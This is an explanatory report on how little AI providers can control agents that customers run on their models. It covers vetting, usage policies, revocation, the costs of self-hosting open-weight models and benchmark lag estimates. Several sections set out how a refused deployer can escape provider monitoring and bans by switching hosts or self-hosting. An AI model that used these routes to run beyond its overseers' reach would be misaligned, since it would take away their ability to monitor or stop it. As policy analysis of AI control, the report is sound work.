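# Open-weight models as a way around AI providers' control over agent deployments

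## What can an AI provider control when someone else runs an agent on its model?

An AI provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs an AI model on its own computers and sells access to it over the internet. Customers can use this access to build agents, which are programs that use the model to search, write, buy and sell on the customer's behalf, over many steps and with little supervision. The provider can refuse a customer, monitor the requests that the agent sends, and close the account. However, other developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a customer whom a provider has refused can run one of those instead. How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on how good the downloadable model is and how much the provider could have controlled in the first place.

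### Models, weights and agents

A trained model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its parameters or *weights*, which training adjusts until the model does its work well. Anyone who has a file of the weights, fairly standard software and enough suitable chips can run the model without asking anybody. With a *closed model*, the developer keeps the file, and outsiders reach the model only through an interface run by the developer or a partner. This is usually an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download it, run it and modify it. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases such models. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, since the developer can keep the training data and code secret.

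From here on, the *provider* is the company that serves a closed model and decides who may use it and for what. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that builds and runs an agent on a model. Deployers can run an open-weight model on their own or rented hardware, which is *self-hosting*, or buy access from an *inference host*. An inference host runs open-weight models on its own servers and, like a provider, can refuse customers.

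An *agent* is a model connected to tools and run in a loop. The deployer's software sends the model an instruction and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a step, such as a search for suppliers. The software carries out that step, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. A long run can go through thousands of these rounds. The provider has to host only the model. The deployer usually controls the tools, the passwords, the money, the record of earlier work and the rule for when to stop. This division causes most of the difficulty in controlling agents from the provider's side.

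A *bounded agent* has set limits on its goal, budget, running time, permissions and resources. For example, the owner of an online shop might tell an agent to fill 20 orders, give it $2,000 to buy the goods and a login at one supplier, and have the software stop when the last parcel has gone out or the money has run out. The shop would have an *unbounded agent* if the owner instead told the agent to make as much profit as it can, let it reinvest what it earns and set no end date. That agent would never finish, because more profit is always possible, and extra money, accounts and computing power would nearly always help it make more. Neither instruction is harmful on its face. Many real deployments fall somewhere between the two, such as a profit-seeking agent with a monthly spending cap.

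If a provider refuses to serve the owner of the second agent, the owner may switch to another model that serves the same purpose, which is called *substitution* here. The owner's loss from switching depends on the *capability gap*, the difference between what the best closed and best open-weight models can do at a given time. The *lag* is this difference measured in time, as the number of months earlier that a closed model reached the level of today's best open-weight model.

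### Four powers over a deployer

*Provider vetting* means the checks a provider makes on a deployer and its intended use, both before granting access and while access lasts. The provider has four powers.

An AI provider can decide whom to accept as a customer. It can ask for a name, a country, a means of payment and a description of the planned use, and so learn who the deployer is and what they are willing to say about the agent's goal. An honest shop owner would disclose, if asked, that the second agent has no end date. But the answer only describes a plan, which the deployer can later change. Changing one sentence can turn an agent for 20 orders into an agent for endless profit without changing anything in the provider's records. Banned customers can also try to return under another name, which is presumably why Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using a different account to get around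 a ban.

Everyone who gets access to the model has to accept the provider's terms of use. The terms establish who is responsible for an agent's actions and give the provider grounds for cutting the agent off later, but they give the provider no information about it. A provider can also set terms that it cannot check. For example, a clause that capped an agent's purchases at $2,000 would bind the shop owner by contract, but because the payments go through the owner's bank, the provider would learn of a breach only by chance or through a complaint.

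Monitoring and filtering come closest to the agent itself, because the provider handles the actual text. OpenAI's services agreement lets it use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which govern developers' access to its Gemini models, provide for logging paying customers' prompts and the model's responses for a limited period to detect violations. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a combination of automated systems and human reviewers. Google Cloud customers get more privacy. In the Google Cloud *Service terms*, the company promises not to keep prompts outside the customer's account for longer than it needs to produce the output, unless the customer permits or instructs otherwise. This protects confidentiality but makes it harder to spot patterns that take weeks to appear.

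Filters are one kind of *safeguard*, the industry's term for a measure against harmful use. Developers train some safeguards into the model, so that it refuses certain requests, and providers place others around it, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. All of these work best where the harm is visible in the text, as in a request for malicious code. An open-ended goal is not as reliably visible. If the deployer writes "maximise profit" into the agent's instructions, the provider can read it, and it can also see that an account has been busy day and night for a month. It cannot see the stopping rule in the deployer's software or the balance in the shop's account. Even an agent whose payment card has a hard limit may have the same words in its instructions. A deployer may also keep the overall goal in its own program and send the model only single tasks, as many ordinary business systems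 do. Both shop agents would send requests like "compare these three quotes", "answer this customer" and "suggest a price for the blue mugs", and a reviewer who looked at only one request could not tell which agent had sent it.

The fourth power is to revoke access. Anthropic reserves the right to warn a customer it merely suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI may suspend a business customer if the law requires it, if the customer breaches OpenAI's agreement or policies, or if suspension is needed to prevent harm. Under its *Service terms*, OpenAI may also remove GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share, at any time, for any reason and without notice. According to its help page, Google notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict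 their accounts after repeated ones, and hears appeals.

A provider can revoke access to its model without knowing the agent's goal, though doing so doesn't reveal that goal. Once access is cut off, the agent halts at its next step, whether it is bounded or unbounded. Revocation is therefore the strongest of the four powers over an agent that is already running, and the one that depends least on the deployer's honesty. It doesn't undo what the agent has already bought, sent or signed, and the deployer keeps the software, accounts and records and can use them with another model.

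### The GPT-3 application review

For about two years, OpenAI used the first power much more heavily than any large provider appears to use it now. In June 2020 it opened an API to GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text a customer gave it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. Sales would pay for research. Few besides larger companies could have run such large models themselves. And an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to a published model after harmful uses turn up. OpenAI had already had this last concern about GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, when it feared uses such as disinformation.

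OpenAI therefore approved both customers and use cases. Every application had to pass a production review before it went live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported this kind of use, how risky it was, who the end users were and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They also asked, "How open-ended is the application?" OpenAI called an application open-ended if people could use it to produce large amounts of text from any prompt they liked, and it considered such applications especially prone to misuse. The definition didn't depend on an application's goals, so it included a chat toy with no goal and might have excluded an unbounded agent, such as a program that traded a single product for profit indefinitely.

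The remedies for the two senses overlap. OpenAI's recommended constraints included a human in the loop, restrictions on who could use the application, limits on input and output length, a limited range of topics, and active monitoring. A deployer who adopted all of them would have found it hard to run an agent without supervision, whatever its goal.

According to Packt's *Going live*, a chapter in a programming handbook, an application was live and needed approval once it served the model's outputs to more than five people, including colleagues. A developer who went live without approval risked losing access immediately and without warning, possibly permanently. Because the threshold was based on audience size, an agent that traded on its owner's account and wrote to nobody would have stayed below it, however ambitious its goal.

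In the review form, OpenAI asked for a description of the use case in no more than five lines and a video of each feature, in which the developer had to try at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. It also asked about the length of inputs and outputs, the kinds of users, limits on the rate of use, human involvement and monitoring. The form also covered the quota of tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text) that OpenAI would allot to the application. It listed prices for two models, and on davinci, the more expensive one, $100 bought just under 1.7 million tokens. OpenAI therefore saw something close to a budget for each application's use of the model. It typically answered within two business days with an approval, a question or a refusal.

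OpenAI approved narrow applications more readily. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* walks through building a program that answers questions only from a file its developer has supplied, and says it belongs to a class that OpenAI's guidelines described as almost always approvable, though approval was not guaranteed. In the OpenAI forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer, jkane, asked whether safety was the main test. An OpenAI employee confirmed that it was and added that the company tried to send feedback with its refusals so that developers could amend their products. In those years, a refusal was often the start of a negotiation. Developers also had to take refusals seriously, because they could not easily find a model like GPT-3 elsewhere.

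Reviewing applications one at a time suits a small market. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), just over 300 applications were running on the model, and tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for API access but still reviewed applications before launch. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that from 25 October 2022, developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. The submission form asked for a description of about two sentences and a short screen recording. OpenAI also required developers to send an identifier for each end user, which helps a provider trace misuse to a person. On 9 November 2022 the company dropped registration as well and announced that it would use both automated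 and manual methods to look for violations.

The October entry gives little explanation beyond a move to an "outcomes-based approach." A retrospective on the API's first two years suggests a plausible motive. OpenAI found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, which gave it some reason to watch what customers do and spend less effort on what they plan. As a result, nobody at the provider routinely asks about an agent's goal any more. Between 2020 and 2022, a reviewer could have asked, and refused the application if the customer had no good answer.

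### Who needs approval in 2026

Most customers can now get general access. Developers using the Gemini API must be at least 18, be in a country that Google serves, use the API for professional or business purposes and accept the terms. OpenAI has not brought registration back. The owner of the online shop could connect either agent to one of these models without describing the agent to anyone.

Providers have kept prior approval for selected cases. Google may review applications that run with less restrictive safety settings. OpenAI requires its approval for national-security, intelligence and law-enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. A product that merely contains an OpenAI model does not count as an intermediary. OpenAI may also exempt a partner from some of its prohibitions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards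 and the partner's commitments. The exemption covers only that partner and that use. This resembles the 2020 review, but for a handful of customers.

Vetting before access has also returned in cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders use the same skills to find weaknesses in a network, so a filter that stops attackers also hinders defenders. Anthropic permits security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, but its real-time safeguards may block such work for ordinary customers. Those who need more access can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, and a similar programme exists for the life sciences. Only users whom Anthropic has vetted therefore get the strongest cyber capabilities, while everyone else uses its models with the filters in place. The policy leaves the admission criteria to the programmes. It separates permitted from prohibited security work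 by whether the user owns the system or has the owner's permission, regardless of whether a person or an agent does the work or how long the agent runs.

### What current usage policies require of agents

The current usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regulate actions and contain no rule on an agent's goal, budget or running time. A deployer may tell an agent to maximise profit indefinitely on any of the three companies' models, as long as the agent's actions stay within the rules. Several of the rules apply to agents, and some would slow down an agent deployed without limits.

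OpenAI's policy, in force since 20 November 2026, prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including finance, credit, housing and employment. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) applied this rule to high-stakes "decisions"; the new text also covers actions, transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. An agent that managed flats for profit would need a human reviewer before it evicted a tenant, but an agent could reprice mugs without one.

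Anthropic makes deployers responsible for their agents' compliance with its policy, including what the agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. According to ConductAtlas, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026. A separate Anthropic page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, gives examples of what agents must not do, including mass surveillance, click farming, breaking into other people's accounts and making unauthorised payments. Every example concerns a harmful act, and none describes an agent with an open-ended goal.

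Anthropic requires hard limits in one case, when an agent controls machinery that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and the equipment or a controller that does not depend on the model's output must enforce any limits on speed, force, temperature or dose. If the connection to Anthropic's service fails, the machine must stop or hold a safe state. These requirements nearly define bounded operation. The policy has no similar requirement for limits on money or time, although a bank could enforce a spending cap independently of the model in the same way.

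Google's Gemini API terms make deployers of agentic services solely responsible for the agent's actions, the access they give it and its supervision. Deployers also must not automatically bypass a request for human confirmation, which limits the agent's autonomy, but only when it makes such a request. The business terms in Google's *Gemini Enterprise* divide responsibility in much the same way. Google Cloud defines AI agents as goal-oriented systems that may act "in a supervised or autonomous manner", so the company expects some of them to run unattended. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also requires human supervision for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in fields such as employment, finance and housing.

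The nearest thing to a rule on bounds is in the terms for one of OpenAI's own products, not in the usage policies. On 30 September 2026, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, OpenAI changed its terms for users of its autonomous agents, which it calls Dots. Users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what the agents do, and they are liable for the transactions the agents make. The summary gives no figure for money or time. The user decides what is appropriate, so even a reckless user could believe that they had complied.

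Providers have reasonable grounds not to restrict the goals that deployers give agents. Ordinary companies pursue profit with no end date, so banning instructions to do the same would block many harmless deployments along with the worrying ones. A provider would also struggle to enforce the ban because it can see little of what the deployer does. A rule on budgets or running time would be easier to state, and a provider could enforce part of it by capping what an account may spend on the model, much as the GPT-3 quotas did. That cap would not limit what the agent spends elsewhere.

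For now, a provider that refuses a deployer will generally do so because of something like suspected fraud or an unapproved use in national security, not because the agent lacks bounds. It could still refuse an unbounded agent. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. But the provider would be judging a single customer, and would first have to find out what the agent was for.

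## What can a refused deployer run instead, and what does it cost?

If a provider asks the owner of the online shop what the profit-seeking agent is for, dislikes the answer and closes the account, the owner only needs to replace the model. They can go to another closed provider, buy access to an open-weight model from an inference host, or download the weights and run them on rented or owned machines. For a single agent, hosted access to an open model is usually the cheapest way to get a capable replacement, but the host can still monitor how the model is used. Self-hosting a large model costs tens of thousands of dollars a month, although a small one can run on a gaming computer.

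### Who could still see or stop the agent

Another closed provider would have the same powers as the one that refused, but it would not know about the refusal unless the two companies share information about customers. General access no longer requires a description of the agent, so the owner might never have to describe it again.

An inference host can see about as much of an agent's activity as an AI provider can, and it can also cut the agent off under its own rules. But if one host closes the account, the agent's owner can often buy access to the same weights from another. Some developers also host their own models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 and sells access to it. Hugging Face, best known as a library of downloadable models, passes customers' requests on to a choice of hosts, so both Hugging Face and the host may be able to intervene.

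A cloud company that only rents out machines sees much less. It knows who is paying and can measure how hard the machine is working. It can also switch the machine off, which halts the agent at its next step. It would have to inspect the customer's machine to read the prompts, which it has no routine reason to do. It is more likely to act because of an unpaid bill, a complaint or a court order than because of the agent's goal.

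If the owner buys the hardware, no AI or cloud company has any control over the agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up monitoring, filters and account bans, because these all require control over access to the model. The shop's bank, suppliers and internet company could still stop parts of the agent's work, but they would see only its payments and messages, not the instructions behind them.

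### Why the agent's software carries over

An agent's software exchanges text with the model in a fixed format, and the makers of open models have largely adopted the closed providers' formats. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, for example, offers an interface compatible with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's. vLLM, a free program for running large models, has a guide to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, *GLM-5.2* (2026), with sample code that uses OpenAI's software library. That code differs from an ordinary OpenAI program mainly in the address it contacts and the model it names.

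In popular agent programs, switching to an open model can require only a change of settings. In March 2026, when Anthropic was limiting the use of Claude subscriptions in open agent platforms such as OpenClaw, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) showed users how to move their agents to an open model. To use a hosted model, they needed a new access key and model name. Hugging Face also suggested that users ask a coding agent to make the switch.

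A model may also work about as well in software built for a competitor's models as in its own developer's. Moonshot AI tested Kimi K3 on its in-house coding benchmark, and the model scored 72.9 with Moonshot's own agent program and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, it scored 67.5 with Moonshot's program and 67.3 with a simple independent one.

A deployer who switches models still has to make some adjustments to the agent, but doesn't have to rebuild it. Kimi K3 is designed to receive its complete earlier messages, including its reasoning, so a deployer whose software discards the reasoning has to change that software. Instructions tuned to one model may also work less well with another.

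### The machines a large open model needs

The main hardware constraint is memory. For a large model to run at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes, so a model with 750 billion parameters takes about 750 GB at one byte each, or 375 GB at half a byte. Developers save space by rounding the parameters more coarsely, which usually reduces quality slightly.

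GLM-5.2 is about this size. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 39 billion of 743 billion. This reduces computation but saves hardly any memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

The machine also needs memory for the text the agent is working on. vLLM's guide gives a minimum of 893 GB for the one-byte version of GLM-5.2, about a fifth more than the weights alone. The minimum for Nvidia's compressed version is 558 GB. That is well above 375 GB, partly because Nvidia stored only some of the parameters at half a byte, so the file is about 465 GB. A single standard data-centre server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 GB, enough for the one-byte version.

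Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 TB of memory at half a byte each. Eight B200 chips, a newer Nvidia type with 180 GB each, hold 1.44 TB, which would leave almost no working space. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model needs at least 16 B200s and barely fits on one server with eight B300s, which have more memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. That advice suits a company with many users better than the owner of one agent.

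Rental prices for these chips vary widely. The hosting company Spheron (2026) charged $5.52 an hour for each H200 on 31 October 2026, or $44.16 for a server with eight. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $6.88 for the H200 on 28 November, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. A week earlier, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page listed the B200 at $6.94 and the B300 at $7.59. Most of that difference must come from how the two sources measure prices, since EconoTimes reported that the B300's price fell during the week.

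The ranges below combine these prices. The 30-day figures are for a machine that runs all the time, as it would for an agent with no end date.

| Model | Chips | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 at about half a byte per parameter | 4 H200s | $22–28 | $15,900–19,800 |
| GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter | 8 H200s | $44–55 | $31,800–39,600 |
| Kimi K3 at half a byte per parameter | 8 B300s | $61–87 | $43,700–62,500 |
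| Kimi K3 at half a byte per parameter | 16 B200s | $111–152 | $79,900–109,700 |

The model would barely fit on the smallest set-up, four H200s. Spheron puts their combined memory at 564 GB, which would leave the agent little room for long texts.

Buying a server makes sense only for long-term use. The research group Epoch AI says in *Our latest work* that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, eight would cost $240,000, as much as renting the H200 server at Spheron's price for between seven and eight months. The owner would also have to pay for the rest of the server, electricity and cooling. But such servers are ordinary commercial products, and Dell lists one with B300 chips as compatible with Kimi K3.

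### Cost per run and the break-even point

AISI's tests give a rough idea of what hosted access costs. AISI had agents attack a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and allowed each run up to 100 million tokens. A run of that length cost roughly $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Agents use so many tokens because their software resends the accumulated text at each step. Hosts usually charge much less for recently processed text that they have cached, which presumably helps explain how 100 million tokens can cost about a dollar.

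These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted access, so they don't show what it costs to run the weights on one's own machine. AISI's actual costs may also have differed, because it did not use the developers' own services for the open models. The cost of a run also depends on how much the agent gets done, so AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

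Open-weight models are not always much cheaper. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared hosted prices in July 2026 and found that the median leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was roughly 90% cheaper.

Suppose the shop's agent uses 100 million tokens a day. Over 30 days, the owner would pay about $2,550 for Opus, $1,380 for hosted GLM-5.2 or $36 for hosted DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running GLM-5.2 on the H200 server at Spheron's price would cost about $31,800, or 23 times as much as the hosted version.

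An hour on that server costs $44.16, nearly the same as one 100-million-token run at the hosted price. Self-hosting around the clock therefore breaks even at about 23 such runs, or 2.3 billion tokens, a day. A single agent that sends 100,000 tokens at each step would have to take a step every 3.8 seconds to use that many. A shop agent that waits for suppliers' websites and customers' replies will be far slower. A deployer with dozens of busy agents might use enough tokens to break even, provided that the server can process about 27,000 a second, most of them from its cache.

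The break-even point depends on the rent. It rises to about 29 runs a day at EconoTimes' price for the H200, and falls to 14 at Spheron's spot price of $3.35 per chip, though a cloud company can usually take back "spot" machines at short notice. In November 2026, self-hosting was becoming less competitive on price. Silicon Data's usage-weighted average price for a million tokens fell from $0.79 to $0.65 in the week to 21 November, although some of the fall may reflect a shift towards cheaper models. H200 rents rose by 14.7% the following week, according to EconoTimes.

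A bounded agent is cheaper to self-host because its owner can stop renting the server when the job is done. If the agent with 20 orders to fill needed the H200 server for four hours, the rent would be $177. The owner of the agent with no end date has to keep paying for a server, even when the agent has little to do.

Few deployers with one or two agents would therefore self-host a large model to save money. In this example, the shop owner would pay an extra $30,000 a month, mainly to keep the prompts private and to prevent a host from closing the account. An owner who only wants the agent back would use a host. This matters for oversight because many refused deployers are likely to use another company that can see the text, even though the weights are free to download.

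### Models that fit on one computer

Self-hosting becomes far cheaper if the owner accepts a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises its August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier AI (the best models available) within a year or less. According to Epoch's text, preserved on the Longterm Wiki, one top gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. At the prices above, a month of Opus would cost the shop owner slightly more than that.

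Epoch based the comparison on general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and user preference, using models of up to about 40 billion parameters that run on the newest gaming card. It warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for benchmarks, so the real lag might be somewhat longer. Agents also need to keep track of a task over thousands of steps and recover from mistakes, and good scores on separate questions are weak evidence that a model can do this.

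Later evidence on consumer hardware is patchy. In its March 2026 post, Hugging Face recommended a 35-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family for users whose computers had 32 GB of memory. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take about 17.5 GB, which leaves room for a fairly long text. But Hugging Face advised users who wanted the best models to use hosted ones. Tunguz wrote in 2026 that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o after 23 months. The comparison is based on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems.

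Epoch has since published several estimates of how far open models trail closed ones, but these use the best open model of any size, including models that need a server like the ones above. Epoch's list of work on open models, which runs to late October 2026, contains no update of the consumer-hardware finding. A small model could probably answer the shop's customers and compare quotes, but it is much less certain that one could do the refused agent's whole job, which was to run the shop profitably for months.

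### Skill, reliability and maintenance

A deployer who self-hosts has to do work that a provider's price normally covers, and with a new model this can be hard. LMSYS, which maintains the serving program SGLang, had to adapt its software to Kimi K3's unusual design. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that "most of a serving stack's assumptions break somewhere." The vLLM team could offer only ready-made software packages at launch, because the model depended on a complicated set of components, several still in pre-release versions. Even for GLM-5.2, vLLM's guide directs users to the latest development version if they want to combine tool use, which agents need, with a feature that speeds up text generation.

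A deployer's skill also affects how much work it gets from the chips it rents. The vLLM team raised Kimi K3's writing speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 chips by adding a small model that drafts text for the large one to check. The draft model is public, but a deployer who couldn't get it working would pay the same rent for about a third of the speed. Caching makes a similar difference. Moonshot reports reusing cached text more than 90% of the time for coding work on its own tuned system, according to Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*. A new self-hosted system starts without that tuning, so its owner may need many more chips for the same work than the hosted price suggests.

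Machines may also be hard to find. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page, on-demand rentals of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, were sold out from February to April 2026. SemiAnalysis' price index stayed at around $2.80 an hour in February and March, so a deployer who looked only at the index would have underestimated the shortage.

Once the agent is running, the owner has to deal with every failure. A host can move customers to another server when one breaks down, but if an owner's only server breaks down, the agent is idle until someone repairs the server. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 (SemiAnalysis, *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*), so an owner should be able to upgrade on the same server. Moving to Kimi K3 would require more memory and different serving software. The owner could also run the same weights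 for years, because no provider can alter or withdraw a downloaded copy, though competitors with newer models might gradually take the shop's customers.

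## How far behind are open-weight models on the work agents do?

An owner who moves the shop's agent to an open-weight model gets a model as capable as the best closed models were some months earlier. In early December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind on a broad index of tests. On long tasks that a model carries out alone, most estimates of the gap are between roughly five and eight months. Many of these estimates come from cybersecurity, where governments have done much of the testing, so they are only a rough guide to how well an open model would run a shop.

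### Lag and gap

To compute a lag, a researcher scores open and closed models on the same scale and counts the time since the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as well as the best open one. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates the lag for 3 December with an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

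The capability gap on the same day was 31 points, because Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. A lag in months is easier for most people to grasp than a gap in index points, but the two can move separately. The release of Fable 5.2 widened the gap immediately but didn't change the lag, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still level with Fable 5.1. When nobody releases a new model, the lag grows by a day every day while the gap stays the same.

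The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days of its lag are the time that has passed since. An estimate made on release day will therefore be lower than an average over several months. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024), 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo (1 December 2026). Ergo is the leading open model from a US company, so a deployer who can't use Chinese models, perhaps because a customer forbids it, is about six months behind instead of three.

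Like any lag of this kind, the 93 days measure the age of a level that an open model has already reached. Open developers may take more or less time to match Fable 5.2.

### Three months, four months or six

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed by three months on average, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When it repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

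For the second estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day of the period and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This rule is generous, because a model that is probably somewhat worse can still count as level. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

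The generous rule helps explain why the lag is four months when the 8-point gap seems larger. Epoch likens that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A deployer who hears "four months" may therefore expect a smaller loss than the 8 points represent.

The gap may have narrowed over the summer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 5 points on Epoch's index on 1 September. But short-term trends in these figures are unreliable. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on an Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 of the firm's benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure for that December date, on a related index, is a lag of 93 days.

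### Public tests and private tests

Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, or even on the questions themselves. Epoch warns that its estimates of the gap may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

One way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to count the months between a closed model first passing a given benchmark score and an open model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In about 110 of these comparisons across 17 benchmarks, open models in spring 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

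Tuning is probably only part of the explanation. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often query open models through other inference hosts instead of the developers' own services. A badly configured host can make an open model perform slightly worse than it should. That would exaggerate the model's own lag, though a deployer refused by closed providers would get the same degraded version from the same host. Some tests are also less private than they seem. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and closed models may have been exposed to questions from other private tests through their interfaces. Both would favour closed models.

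The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took more care over the hosting when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on chips it controlled, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working properly. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

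CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It considered two of them free of contamination. One was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outside companies may have seen. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a working program in a different programming language.

To combine the results, CAISI used a method from educational testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' successes and failures. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek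 V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

These averages combine very different results. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by small margins on four of the five science and mathematics tests and was a point behind on the fifth. It trailed by 14 to 17 percentage points on the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and two of the fields had only one test each among the nine, so the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst carry about half the weight. The eight-month gap is arguably due in part to that weighting, but the weighting may be about right for someone who wants to run an agent, because PortBench and the cyber test require long work with tools, while the mathematics tests consist of separate questions. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results, so it can't have picked them to make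 DeepSeek look bad.

Critics have also objected that CAISI's scores don't match other people's, but CAISI compared all the models under its own rules. It averages the scores differently and sets its own limits on how much text a model may process. On ARC-AGI-2, this lowered the American models' scores by about six points. CAISI gave Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%, against about 69% and 85% from the benchmark's organisers. Comparing CAISI's 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro with the organisers' scores for closed models would therefore exaggerate the lag.

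DeepSeek V4 Pro soon stopped being the best open model. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That six-month gap matches Epoch's stricter figure for the first half of the year, although the two organisations used different tests.

### Simulated attacks

Cybersecurity tests are useful evidence about agents in general, because a model has to plan, use tools, read the results and recover from mistakes over many steps. AISI, the British institute, ran two kinds. One kind consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which was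 five months older. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

The long kind was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network from AISI's cost comparison. It has about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when new.

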